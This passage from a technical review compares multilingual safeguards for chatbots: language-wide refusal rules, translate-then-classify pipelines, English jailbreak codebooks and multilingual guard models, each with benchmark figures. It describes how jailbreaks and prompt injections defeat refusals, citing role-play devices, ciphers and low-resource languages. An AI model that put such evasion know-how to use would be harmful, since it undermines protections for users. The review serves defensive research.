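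A rule limited to high-risk topics costs much less under the following assumptions, all of them invented:

- A fifth of the harmful requests, or 1,000, concern high-risk topics.
- A topic classifier catches 80% of these and flags none of the other harmful requests.
- It wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests.
- The model already refuses 44% of the harmful requests that the classifier flags and 10% of the harmless ones.

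The classifier flags 800 harmful requests, of which the model already refuses 352, so the rule stops 448 more. The classifier also flags 9,950 harmless requests, of which the model already refuses 995.

| | Refuse the whole language | Refuse high-risk topics |
|---|---|---|
| Additional harmful requests refused | 2,800 | 448 |
| Additional harmless requests refused | 895,500 | 8,955 |
| Harmless refused per harmful refused | 320 | 20 |

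The narrower rule stops 16% as many harmful requests as the broader rule and refuses 1% as many harmless ones, and the harmful requests it stops are the most dangerous. But the topic classifier has to work in a language where the model's own safeguards are weak. If it caught only 40% of the high-risk requests and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, the number of harmless requests refused for each harmful one stopped would rise to 200.

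If a developer can change the model's activations, repairing the model may be better than either rule. On the same million requests, the repair that Aziz and colleagues tested would stop about 1,165 more harmful requests and refuse about 27,900 more harmless ones, or about 24 harmless requests refused for each harmful one stopped. The repair would also cover every topic.

There appears to be no published controlled trial of refusing all requests in a language, so arguments for or against it rely on calculations like these.

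### Simple defences that do not refuse a language

Atil and colleagues tested two defences that could replace or supplement a language rule. They used six models, ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, and 200 harmful requests with no special wording to defeat refusal. One defence, self-verification, is a prompt that encourages the model to be safer. They reported how much it changed the rate of unsafe replies, and the "after" figures below are calculated from those changes.

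| Model | English, before → after | Swahili, before → after | Bengali, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% → 0% | 5.5% → 0.5% | 8.0% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5% → 6.5% | 33.0% → 17.0% | 38.0% → 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% → 11.5% | 45.0% → 30.0% | 54.0% → 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 3.0% | 44.5% → 36.0% |

The same prompt nearly eliminated unsafe replies from GPT-4o but more than doubled them for Qwen2.5-7B in English. Atil and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more because they follow instructions better. Languages that were less safe before the defence generally remained less safe after it. The Swahili results are less certain because no native speaker had checked the automatic judge in that language. The unsafe rate excludes invalid replies, so some of the improvement could come from replies that became unusable.

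The other defence was a small classifier that checks replies. Atil and colleagues trained it on replies from Qwen2.5-7B, and it reached an F1 of 0.89 on further replies from that model. On the other models' replies to ordinary harmful requests, its best F1 was 0.68. It caught 89% of the unsafe or invalid replies, but almost half of the replies it flagged were acceptable (precision 0.55). The languages it handled best and worst differed between versions of the classifier.

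Their results also show that a system with strict checks only for low-resource languages would be most exposed in English to prompts designed to defeat refusal. Qwen2.5-14B gave unsafe replies to 99.5% of these prompts in English and 71.0% in Telugu. For ordinary harmful requests, the rates were 2.0% in English and 35.5% in Telugu.

### Whether such rules are fair

When a system refuses a language, speakers of that language lose a service because of the system's own defect. The loss is greatest for people who speak no supported language, and nearly all of them are asking for something harmless. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to coercive control against women, notes that European law prohibits discrimination based on language. It argues that before releasing a model, developers should have to show that it offers comparable protection in every language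 in which they market it. Two of the systems in the study maintained protection in every language tested, which suggests that equal protection is achievable.

Leaving the safety gap open is also unfair to these speakers, who may be the targets of a scam or threat that a model writes in their language. Where the possible harm is severe, such as help with a biological weapon, a narrow and temporary limit can be justified even if it blocks some legitimate questions. The same argument does not justify refusing requests for recipes or homework help. Any limit also requires evidence that the particular model fails in that language, and a plan to lift the limit once protection improves.

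Such limits can be short-lived. AWS announced support for French and Spanish in December 2024 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages* (2024). Six months later, it announced support for up to 60 languages in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). AWS's list of supported languages for harmful content now includes Kannada but not Yoruba.

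## Translating the request into English before judging it

A system that cannot reliably judge a request in Amharic may still judge an English translation reliably, because classifiers for English are more mature. Translate-then-classify therefore needs no safety data in the user's language, but translation errors carry over into the judgement.

### How the pipeline works

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a pipeline of this kind for 132 languages. It carries out the first three of these steps, and the developer of a chatbot would add the fourth:

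1. A detector identifies the language. English text skips the next step.
2. A translation model turns the text into English.
3. A safety model with 3 billion parameters writes a short assessment of the English text and labels it safe or unsafe.
4. If the label is safe, the chatbot answers in the user's language. If not, it sends a refusal in that language.

A detection error can defeat the whole pipeline. If the detector labels romanised Hindi as English, for example, the safety model receives it untranslated.

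The translator can be a separate system, such as Google Translate, or the chatbot itself. A separate translator can handle languages that the chatbot knows poorly, whereas a chatbot that does not understand a request in Igbo cannot translate it reliably. Some developers may also want the chatbot to answer the English version, but it is then only as safe as it is in English. That would be a poor choice for the Grok models that Zhang and colleagues tested, which were least safe in English.

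The same pipeline can check replies. Upadhayay and Behzadan tested X-Guard on 500 replies from a model without safety training, translated into all 132 languages. X-Guard was 97.2% accurate in English but only 70.4% accurate across all languages. They traced low scores in several languages to translation failures. Their translator originally covered about 50 languages, and they trained it further on harmful text because they suspected it had seen little of it. On BLEU, a 0–100 measure of overlap with a reference translation, the translator reached 39.7 in the original languages but only 19.1 in the new ones.

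X-Guard's accuracy was low even in some languages with plenty of data. It scored about 70% in French and 71% in Spanish, compared with 87% and 81% for Llama Guard 3, which needs no translation. In Hindi, X-Guard did better, scoring 85% to Llama Guard 3's 73%.

### Results for toxic comments

Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, compared translating comments before classifying them with classifying them directly, in 17 languages. They used ten datasets of comments that people had written and labelled for toxicity, including insults and hate speech. They tested eight open toxicity classifiers and five translators: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Meta's dedicated translation model NLLB, and a version of Llama fine-tuned for translation.

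The table gives the AUC of the best system of each type. Some direct classifiers had already trained on comments from the same dataset, which gave them an advantage, so these have their own column.

| Language | Direct, unfamiliar dataset | Direct, familiar dataset | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
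| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 0.44 | – | 0.44 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Translation beat classifiers unfamiliar with the dataset in 13 of 16 languages, lost in Arabic and Hindi, and tied in Hebrew. But in six of the 16 languages, both methods scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance, so translation's wins in four of them (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) mean little. In the other ten languages, translation won in nine. Against classifiers familiar with the dataset, it won in three of seven languages, lost in Russian and Spanish, and tied in French and Italian.

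The comparison is somewhat biased towards translation, because Bell and colleagues chose the best system after seeing the test scores and had more combinations of translator and classifier to choose from than direct classifiers. When they used the same multilingual classifier with and without translation, translation still gave better results in 12 of 16 languages.

Translation helped more when a language had more web text and when the translation was better, so it could widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. Amharic is an exception, with the least web text of the 17 languages and the highest translated score, but that result comes from a single set of 1,501 comments. Lemofouet and colleagues overstate the study's results when they summarise it as showing that translation always does better in most low-resource languages.

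Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate in six of seven low-resource languages when it translated the text into English and judged the translation than when it judged the original. Passing Llama's translation to a small English classifier was more accurate still, again in six of seven, so a model can be more useful for translating a request than for judging it.

Language models sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, which leaves the classifier with nothing useful to judge. Fine-tuning Llama on translation reduced these refusals in every language. It also raised the AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly high-resource ones, but sometimes lowered accuracy in low-resource ones.

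These results are only indirect evidence about chatbots. A polite request for help making a weapon contains no insults, so a toxicity classifier could miss it even in a perfect translation.

### When translation catches more harm

Let t be the probability that the translation preserves the harm in a harmful request, and r the probability that the English classifier then catches it. Ignoring the few requests that it flags by accident after a bad translation, the pipeline catches a share t × r of harmful requests. If a direct classifier has recall d, translation catches more when

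t × r > d.

Suppose t and r are both 0.9 and the direct classifier has a recall of 0.75. The pipeline catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmful requests, compared with 75% for the direct classifier. With the same classifiers, the two methods would catch the same share if t were 0.75 / 0.9 ≈ 0.83.

The accuracy of the translations from English in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* gives a rough idea of realistic values for t, 91.2% for Swahili and 74.0% for Igbo. With these values, the pipeline would catch about 82% of harmful requests in Swahili but only 67% in Igbo, which is worse than the direct classifier.

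If d is higher than r, even perfect translation cannot help. The strongest commercial models may leave little room for improvement. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports that on MultiJail, the unsafe-reply rates of frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differed by at most one percentage point between high- and low-resource languages.

Mistranslation can also make harmless requests look harmful. Let f be the share of correctly translated harmless requests that the English classifier wrongly flags, and m the share of harmless requests that mistranslation makes look harmful. If the classifier flags the latter as often as truly harmful ones, the pipeline's harmless refusal rate is

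(1 − m)f + mr.

With f = 0.05, m = 0.03 and r = 0.9, this is 0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.9 ≈ 7.6%. If the direct classifier wrongly refuses 5%, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Direct | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 75% | 81% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 7.6% |
| Selectivity | 70 points | 73.4 points |

Translation is no longer more selective once m exceeds about 7%. Even when m is 3%, translation may not be worthwhile if harmful requests are rare. If 0.5% of a million requests are harmful, translation would catch 300 more harmful requests but refuse about 25,400 more harmless ones, or about 85 for each additional harmful request caught.

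A developer could also run both checks and refuse a request if either flags it. If the checks' errors were independent, this would catch 95% of harmful requests and wrongly refuse 12% of harmless ones. In practice, the checks are likely to miss some of the same requests, so together they would catch fewer than 95% of harmful requests.

### Measuring what survives translation

*CultureGuard* (2025), a project to build multilingual safety data, suggests one way to estimate t. It translated English text into another language and back, then compared the safety labels of the original and the result. A change from unsafe to safe shows that the harm was lost in one of the two translations. The test includes errors from both, so it could underestimate t.

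It could also overestimate t, because text translated from English is often easier to turn back into English than text by a native speaker. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) shows how this can happen. The study tested systems that handle ordinary requests, such as setting an alarm, only when they are confident enough. The share of requests handled was 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points higher in English than in other languages. Translating 50,000 inputs into English reduced that gap to between 6.7 and 13.7 points. But the inputs had themselves been translated from English, and 18.4% of the translations back into English matched the original apart from case, punctuation and spacing. X-Guard's test replies were also translated from English, so its accuracy on text by native speakers could be lower than 70.4%.

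### What translation loses

Whether a request is harmful often depends on features that a translator handles badly, such as slang and tone. "Snow" can mean cocaine in English slang, but a literal translation would turn a question about buying it into one about the weather. A translator may also turn a threat into a polite warning, or keep the name of a local extremist group that the English classifier does not recognise.

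*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that shifts in meaning in translation are a particular problem for dialects, mixed-language text and languages with complex word forms. Translators can also introduce toxicity. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes similar problems with translating slang and sarcasm from Arabic to Urdu. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) translated English safety tests into five Indian languages and found that some types of harm survived almost intact while others became distorted or disappeared.

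In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve toxicity when translating from Singlish, a Singaporean blend of English, Malay, Hokkien and other languages. They translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, so their work does not directly test translation into English.

The translation process started with 20 Singlish sentences, half of them harmful. Three language models translated each one, and annotators chose among the results or wrote their own versions over three rounds. The final set included nine machine translations in Chinese, nine in Tamil and two in Malay. The Malay annotators often preferred colloquial spellings that better matched the tone of the original. GPT-4o mini then translated each new sentence, using the most similar of these 20 examples as a guide.

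Annotators rated 200 of the resulting translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone. The table also gives the ratings for the 20 chosen examples and an automatic score for how closely their translations back into Singlish matched the originals.

| Language | New translations | Chosen examples | Back-translation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.83 | 4.07 | 77.1 |
| Malay | 4.09 | 4.08 | 80.1 |
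| Tamil | 2.49 | 3.30 | 80.5 |

The Tamil translations often softened insults or replaced them with polite wording, even when the basic meaning was correct. Tamil had the lowest human ratings but the highest automatic score, so checking a translation by translating it back can miss a loss of tone. The Tamil and Malay ratings came from only two annotators each, and the Tamil annotators may have been stricter. Ge and colleagues did not test whether the method helps a classifier catch more harmful text.

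### Matching requests to English examples

A system can also use English safety data without translation. A multilingual embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists whatever their language. The system can then compare a request's list with those of a fixed set of harmful English examples, called a codebook.

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested this with 13,811 English prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. If f(x) is the embedding of request x, and C is the set of embeddings in the codebook, the score is

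s(x) = max f(x) · c, over all c in C.

Every embedding has length 1, so the score is the cosine similarity to the closest example. The system blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold.

They used four English datasets, which they translated into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The first two consist mainly of prompt injections, which are meant to override a model's instructions and often use standard phrases. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the system catches when it wrongly flags at most about 1% of harmless ones.

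| Dataset | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections, same source as the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Prompt injections, different source | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, varied harmful behaviours | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, broad unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The method worked well on the second dataset, whose attacks closely follow familiar patterns, and its performance fell relatively little with translation. But on Aegis 2.0, it missed over 90% of harmful prompts in every language, including English. A fixed list of attacks is therefore a poor substitute for a classifier when people ask for harmful help in their own words.

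Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter reduced successful attacks on three language models by an average of 96.2% on the first dataset. The strict setting in the table catches only about a quarter of the harmful prompts, so it cannot have produced this result. At a looser setting that caught 98.1% of harmful English prompts in that dataset, the filter also flagged 80.1% of harmless ones. In the other languages, it flagged between 29% and 55% of harmless prompts. With a larger codebook, the filter caught a larger share of harmful prompts but also raised more false alarms.

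A filter that catches most harmful prompts may not prevent most of the harm. On the second dataset, the filter reduced successful attacks by only 50% on average. In one Russian translation, 18.8% of the harmful prompts succeeded against Qwen3-4B without the filter, but 31.0% of those that passed the filter succeeded. The rate rose because the filter blocked a larger share of the prompts that would have failed anyway than of those that would have succeeded.

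Detection also depends on the embedding model. On one Chinese version of the first dataset, the main embedding model caught 21.6% of harmful prompts at the strict setting, while another caught 4.8%. The study included no low-resource languages, for which embeddings may be less reliable.

### Delay, privacy and coverage

| Method | Added work | Who receives the request | Main limit on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
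| Separate translator | Translation and classification | The translation provider, unless the developer runs the translator | Languages the translator handles well |
| Chatbot translates for itself | An extra output from the chatbot, then classification | No additional company, if the classifier runs locally | The chatbot's own knowledge of the language |
| English codebook | One embedding and a search through stored examples | No additional company, if the embedding model runs locally | The embedding model's languages and the harms in the codebook |

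A codebook should usually add the least delay because it does not generate a translation word by word. Translation takes longer for long requests, but a system can hide some of this delay by checking the request while the chatbot prepares its answer. Checking a translated reply is more disruptive because the system has to hold back text that the user would otherwise see as the chatbot writes it.

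Privacy can conflict with accuracy. For nine of the 17 languages that Bell and colleagues tested, the best pipeline used GPT-4o to translate, which means sending users' messages to OpenAI. For the other eight, the best pipeline used Llama or its fine-tuned version, which developers can run on their own computers. Developers can also run NLLB themselves, but it wasn't in the best pipeline for any language.

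X-Guard's results show that a translator's official support for a language is weak evidence that it preserves the harmful meaning of requests in that language. Developers therefore need to test the full pipeline on natural requests in every language, including requests that involve local slang and harms. Many developers of multilingual guard models instead translate the training data once, which removes the translation delay for each request but can build the same translation errors into the classifier.

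## Guard models trained on many languages

Because a multilingual guard model judges each message in its original language, it must recognise harm in every language it covers.

### How developers build a guard

Most multilingual guards come from similar steps. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sets them out for Qwen3Guard, an open guard from Alibaba's Qwen team:

1. Define what counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard has eight categories of harm, including violence, self-harm and copyright violation, and a ninth for requests that try to override a model's instructions.
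2. Collect and label examples. The finished set has 1.19 million requests and replies. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, which reached an F1 above 0.9 against labels from people.
3. Translate the examples. A Qwen translation model put the originals into 15 more languages. The team screened the results for mixed languages, had a model grade them and reviewed a random sample by hand.
4. Fine-tune a language model to give the right label for each example.
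5. Decide how suspicious a message must look before the guard flags it.

The team paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard would not learn to flag the word "make". Because safety-trained models rarely write harmful replies, the team generated the harmful replies with models that had only been pre-trained.

The last step sets the balance between missed harm and false alarms. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe a guard whose first word is always "safe" or "unsafe". Before choosing, the model gives each word a score, z, and the scores convert into a probability:

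p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)].

The guard flags the message if this probability reaches a threshold τ. If "unsafe" scores 1.0 and "safe" scores 1.4, the probability is 0.40, so the guard flags the message at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. A developer can change τ without retraining the guard.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", instead of an adjustable threshold. Strict mode treats controversial messages as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. To create the label, the team trained some models to be strict and others to be lenient, then applied it to the examples on which the models disagreed.

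Neither strict nor loose mode is best on every dataset, because datasets define harm differently. On Aegis, an English test set, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A guard can therefore score badly in a language it handles well if its definition of harm differs from the test's.

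### Encoders, generative guards and activation classifiers

An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts those numbers into a label. A guard built this way cannot write replies or explain its decisions, but it can be very small. The guard that Azime and colleagues trained for African languages has 270 million parameters.

A generative guard is a language model fine-tuned to write its verdict as text. It can also name the type of harm or apply a policy the developer supplies with the message. The Nemotron 3.5 guard, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), does both and also accepts images. It can write out its reasoning before its verdict, but this takes longer and did not consistently raise accuracy. Without reasoning, it took an average of 33 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100 chip to judge a text against a custom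 policy.

Qwen3Guard comes in a generative version and a streaming version. The streaming version classifies each token of a reply as the chatbot produces it, so the system can stop a harmful reply partway through. The streaming version is slightly less accurate than the generative one.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, avoided a separate guard model altogether. Their method, OmniGuard, reads the activations that the main model computes anyway. To find a layer where languages look alike, they gave Llama-3.3-70B English sentences and their translations, and calculated a score for each layer:

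U = (average similarity between a sentence and its translation) − (average similarity between unrelated sentences in the two languages).

The score was highest at layer 57. They then trained a small classifier on the activations at that layer, without changing Llama. On four toxicity tests, average accuracy was 73.4% with layer 57 and 59.1% with the last layer.

OmniGuard took 0.04 seconds to classify a set of harmful prompts, while PolyGuard, a generative guard with 7 billion parameters, took 410 seconds. The 0.04 seconds excludes the main model's computation, which is needed anyway if that model is going to answer. Using OmniGuard to guard a different chatbot would require a lot of extra computation, because the main model would have to run as well. Outside developers also cannot use OmniGuard on closed models.

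### Languages claimed and languages tested

PolyGuard is a Qwen model fine-tuned on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, according to Verma and colleagues. SEALGuard (Shan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a fine-tuned version of SeaLLM, a general model built for Southeast Asia. It covers English and nine languages used in the region, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese.

| Guard | Parameters | Training data | Languages covered | Natural languages in largest test |
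|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 1.91 million examples | 17 | 53 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 1.19 million examples | 119 claimed | 40 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 billion | Human-labelled, public and synthetic data | 12 | 14 with separate scores |
| SEALGuard | 7 billion | 14,800 examples | 10 | 10 |
| OmniGuard | A small classifier on a 70-billion-parameter model | About 103,000 examples | 37 in training, including ciphers | 53 |

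Qwen3Guard's claim to support 119 languages needs the most caution. Qwen lists Swahili, Khmer, Lao and Bashkir among them, but Chinese and English make up almost half of the training data, and all languages outside the thirteen largest together make up less than 6%. In most of the 119 languages, the guard therefore depends on cross-lingual transfer from the Qwen3 model it is built on. Qwen's largest multilingual test of the guard covers only 40 languages.

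Nemotron's developers claim support for only the 12 languages they trained it on. None of these is low-resource by web share, and Hindi and Thai are among those with the least text. On LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety benchmark, the guard scored about as well in two languages outside its training set, Vietnamese (0.719) and Russian (0.722), as it did in English (0.713). Vietnamese and Russian both have plenty of web text, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the guard would work in Yoruba or Lao.

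### Scores on shared tests

The Qwen team compared several guards on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The last column is the average for the 30 languages the team did not report separately.

| Guard | English | Arabic | Indonesian | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
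| ShieldGemma 27B | 76.1 | 59.8 | 66.7 | 58.2 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 90.2 | 75.7 | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 91.6 | 84.8 | 73.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 43.9 |

Multilingual training helps guard models in languages other than English. WildGuard, an English guard model, beat both multilingual guards in English but scored less than half as high as either in the 30 other languages. PolyGuard did well in those languages even though its training data covers only 17 languages.

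Model size matters much more outside English. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 1.9 points higher than the smallest in English and 11.7 points higher in the 30 other languages. But the benefit depends on the test. On PolyGuard's test of replies in 17 languages, the 8-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower than the 4-billion version, at 77.6 against 78.1.

Switching the largest version from strict to loose mode lowered its score by 17 points in English and 40 in the 30 other languages. Loose mode only changes how the system treats messages labelled controversial, so in those languages the guard must have given that label to many toxic prompts it should have called unsafe. A developer who chose loose mode after testing it in English could lose most of the protection in Arabic. Strict mode may be the better default for languages other than English, though these scores don't show how many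 harmless messages it would block.

Wang and Li report an average of 97.3 for their guard on the same benchmark, compared with Qwen3Guard's 85.0. The comparison may be unreliable, because their scores for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard are almost exactly those the Qwen team reported for the 8-billion version. They also found hardly any difference between Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, whereas the Qwen team found a very large one. Wang and Li's guard scored 90.5 in English and 98.6 in the 30 other languages, an unusual pattern that they do not explain.

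Singh and colleagues ran a newer comparison that includes Gemma 3-4B, the general model they built Nemotron on. The table gives F1 scores for prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Nemotron 3.5 | Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| MultiJail | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| PolyGuard's own test | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| XSafety | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
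| Aegis, adapted | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Averaged over the seven multilingual benchmarks, Nemotron and Qwen3Guard were nearly tied, at 0.854 and 0.853. Nemotron's largest lead over Qwen3Guard was on a version of Aegis, NVIDIA's own dataset. Gemma, which had no guard training, was within 0.01 of Nemotron on RTP-LX and MultiJail. Guard training helped more with replies, raising F1 on PolyGuard's test from 0.68 to 0.75.

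### Missed harm and false alarms

An F1 score combines two kinds of error that affect different people. Missed harmful prompts leave people exposed to scams or attacks, while false alarms block ordinary users. Shan and colleagues report precision and recall separately, along with the size of their test set (97,011 harmful and 169,433 harmless prompts). The false alarm rates below are calculated from these figures.

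| Guard | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SEALGuard, 7B | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| SEALGuard method, 1.5B | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 55% | 46% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69% | 1% |
| SeaLLM 7B, no guard training | 85% | 1% |
| SeaLLM 1.5B in NVIDIA's NeMo framework | 11% | 96% |

OpenAI's tool rarely flagged harmless prompts but missed most harmful ones. The smaller Llama Guard flagged harmful and harmless prompts at almost the same rate, so its verdicts did little to distinguish them. The small SeaLLM model in NeMo, a toolkit that adds safety checks without fine-tuning, caught 89% of harmful prompts, but only because it flagged nearly every prompt.

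Language explains only part of Llama Guard's failures. On prompts without tricks to defeat safeguards, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 59% of the harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other languages. The rate for OpenAI's tool fell much more, from 60% to 29%.

SEALGuard's reported results probably overstate its performance. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from safety datasets, so a guard could tell them apart by topic and style, as in the tests by Aziz and colleagues. SEALGuard also had advantages that the other guards lacked, because its training and test prompts came from the same sources, used the same nine tricks to defeat safeguards and passed through the same machine translator.

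Many multilingual tests contain only harmful prompts, and these cannot detect false alarms at all. Precision on such a test is always 1, so

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall),

and a guard that flagged every message would get a perfect score. Nemotron's results on XSafety fit this formula. Its F1 of 0.72 sounds respectable, but its recall was 0.56, which means that it missed 44% of the harmful prompts. Singh and colleagues give another guard, Granite Guardian 3.3, an F1 of 0.74 and a recall of 0.38 on the same benchmark. These cannot both be right, because even with perfect precision a recall of 0.38 gives an F1 of only 0.55.

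The same problem affects the comparison between OmniGuard and PolyGuard. Verma and colleagues report that OmniGuard had higher average accuracy on six multilingual benchmarks, at 86.4% compared with 83.2% for PolyGuard. A classifier that flagged almost nothing scored close to zero on several of these benchmarks, which suggests that they contain only harmful prompts. OmniGuard's lead came from such benchmarks, while PolyGuard was slightly ahead on three toxicity sets that also contain harmless text.

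| Test | OmniGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| MultiJail (harmful only) | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| HarmBench, translated (harmful only) | 89.1% | 66.2% |
| Ukrainian toxicity (mixed) | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| Jigsaw toxicity, translated (mixed) | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| ToxicText, translated (mixed) | 75.1% | 76.5% |

Part of OmniGuard's advantage may therefore come from flagging more messages of every kind. The translated tests also include 20 ciphers, such as base64, which turn English into strings of symbols. PolyGuard's training was not designed for these ciphers.

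Scores for the same guard are hard to combine across papers. Verma and colleagues report that PolyGuard identified 96.4% of XSafety prompts correctly, while Singh and colleagues report that its recall on XSafety was 50%. The two teams must have used different prompts, labels or settings.

### Guards on African-language prompts

AfriGuard is a better test for low-resource languages because its harmful and harmless prompts share the same local scenarios. Azime and colleagues had guard models and general models label each prompt safe or unsafe in AfriGuard's ten African languages. They report a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe prompts in proportion to how many there are of each.

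Nearly half of the guards scored 53.1 or lower. With roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, random guessing would score about 50, and flagging every prompt would score about 33, so these guards were almost useless in the ten languages. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, since the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma scored higher than the 27-billion-parameter version.

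General-purpose models did better. The best open one, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 that other researchers had adapted to African languages, scored 90.6. Closed commercial models generally did well too, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English.

Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harm, while the other guards more often flagged harmless prompts. Closed models had low rates of both errors.

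Every system struggled to classify the type of harm in a prompt. With ten possible categories, the best closed models averaged an F1 of 54, and no guard averaged more than 33. No model scored above 17 on ethical and moral risk, a category that covers manipulation and deception. The comparison disadvantages the guards, which were trained on different categories, and many prompts fit more than one category. But a language rule that blocks only high-risk topics depends on this classification, so it may work poorly in these languages.

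Azime and colleagues then built their own guard model by fine-tuning AfroXLMR, a 270-million-parameter encoder already adapted to African languages, on AfriGuard and a larger synthetic English dataset with scenarios from 40 countries. They describe it as competitive with models up to 30 times its size.

That description is easy to meet, because the large guard in their comparison, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, scored only 53.1. The encoder was also tested on material similar to its training data. The test scenarios were new, but Grok 3 wrote the test prompts as well as the training prompts, and few of them were borderline. The small reply classifier that Atil and colleagues trained did much worse on less familiar material. The encoder is good evidence that a small model can learn to recognize clear-cut harm in ten African languages, but weak evidence of how well it would handle messages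 from real users.

### Training a detector to ignore the language

A guard model trained on translated data may still treat translations of the same prompt differently. It may learn one pattern for harmful English and another for harmful Swahili, with too few Swahili examples to learn the second well. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MLJailDe, a detector designed to avoid this problem when identifying jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

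They used a language model to translate English prompts into each of the other languages several times, then translated the results back. They scored the versions for accuracy, agreement with the original and safety, and kept those that passed a threshold. A translated jailbreak had to still work as an attack, because a harmless mistranslation labeled "jailbreak" would train the detector to flag harmless prompts. The final set has 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 harmless prompts in 11 languages.

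During training, the detector learns to place jailbreaks with the same intent close together, whatever their language, and to keep harmless prompts further away. A typical constraint of this type is

d(a, p) + m < d(a, n),

where d is the distance between two prompts in the detector's internal space, a is a jailbreak, p is a jailbreak with similar intent in another language, n is a harmless prompt and m is a chosen margin. If a Thai version lies 0.9 from its English original and a harmless English prompt lies 0.6 away, the constraint fails, and training pulls the Thai version closer and pushes the harmless prompt away. The training also gives extra weight to jailbreaks, which are the smaller group.

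Jiang and colleagues report that their jailbreak detector, MLJailDe, reached an F1 of 98.5% in its training languages and 97.1% in languages it had not seen. The small drop suggests that it learned something common to all these languages. But jailbreaks often rely on standard devices, such as telling the model to play a character without rules, and Alanova and colleagues' tests of an English codebook showed that these devices survive translation well. A plain request in Hausa for help with a fraud has no such device, so MLJailDe's scores do not show that it would catch one.

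### How much a guard needs to understand

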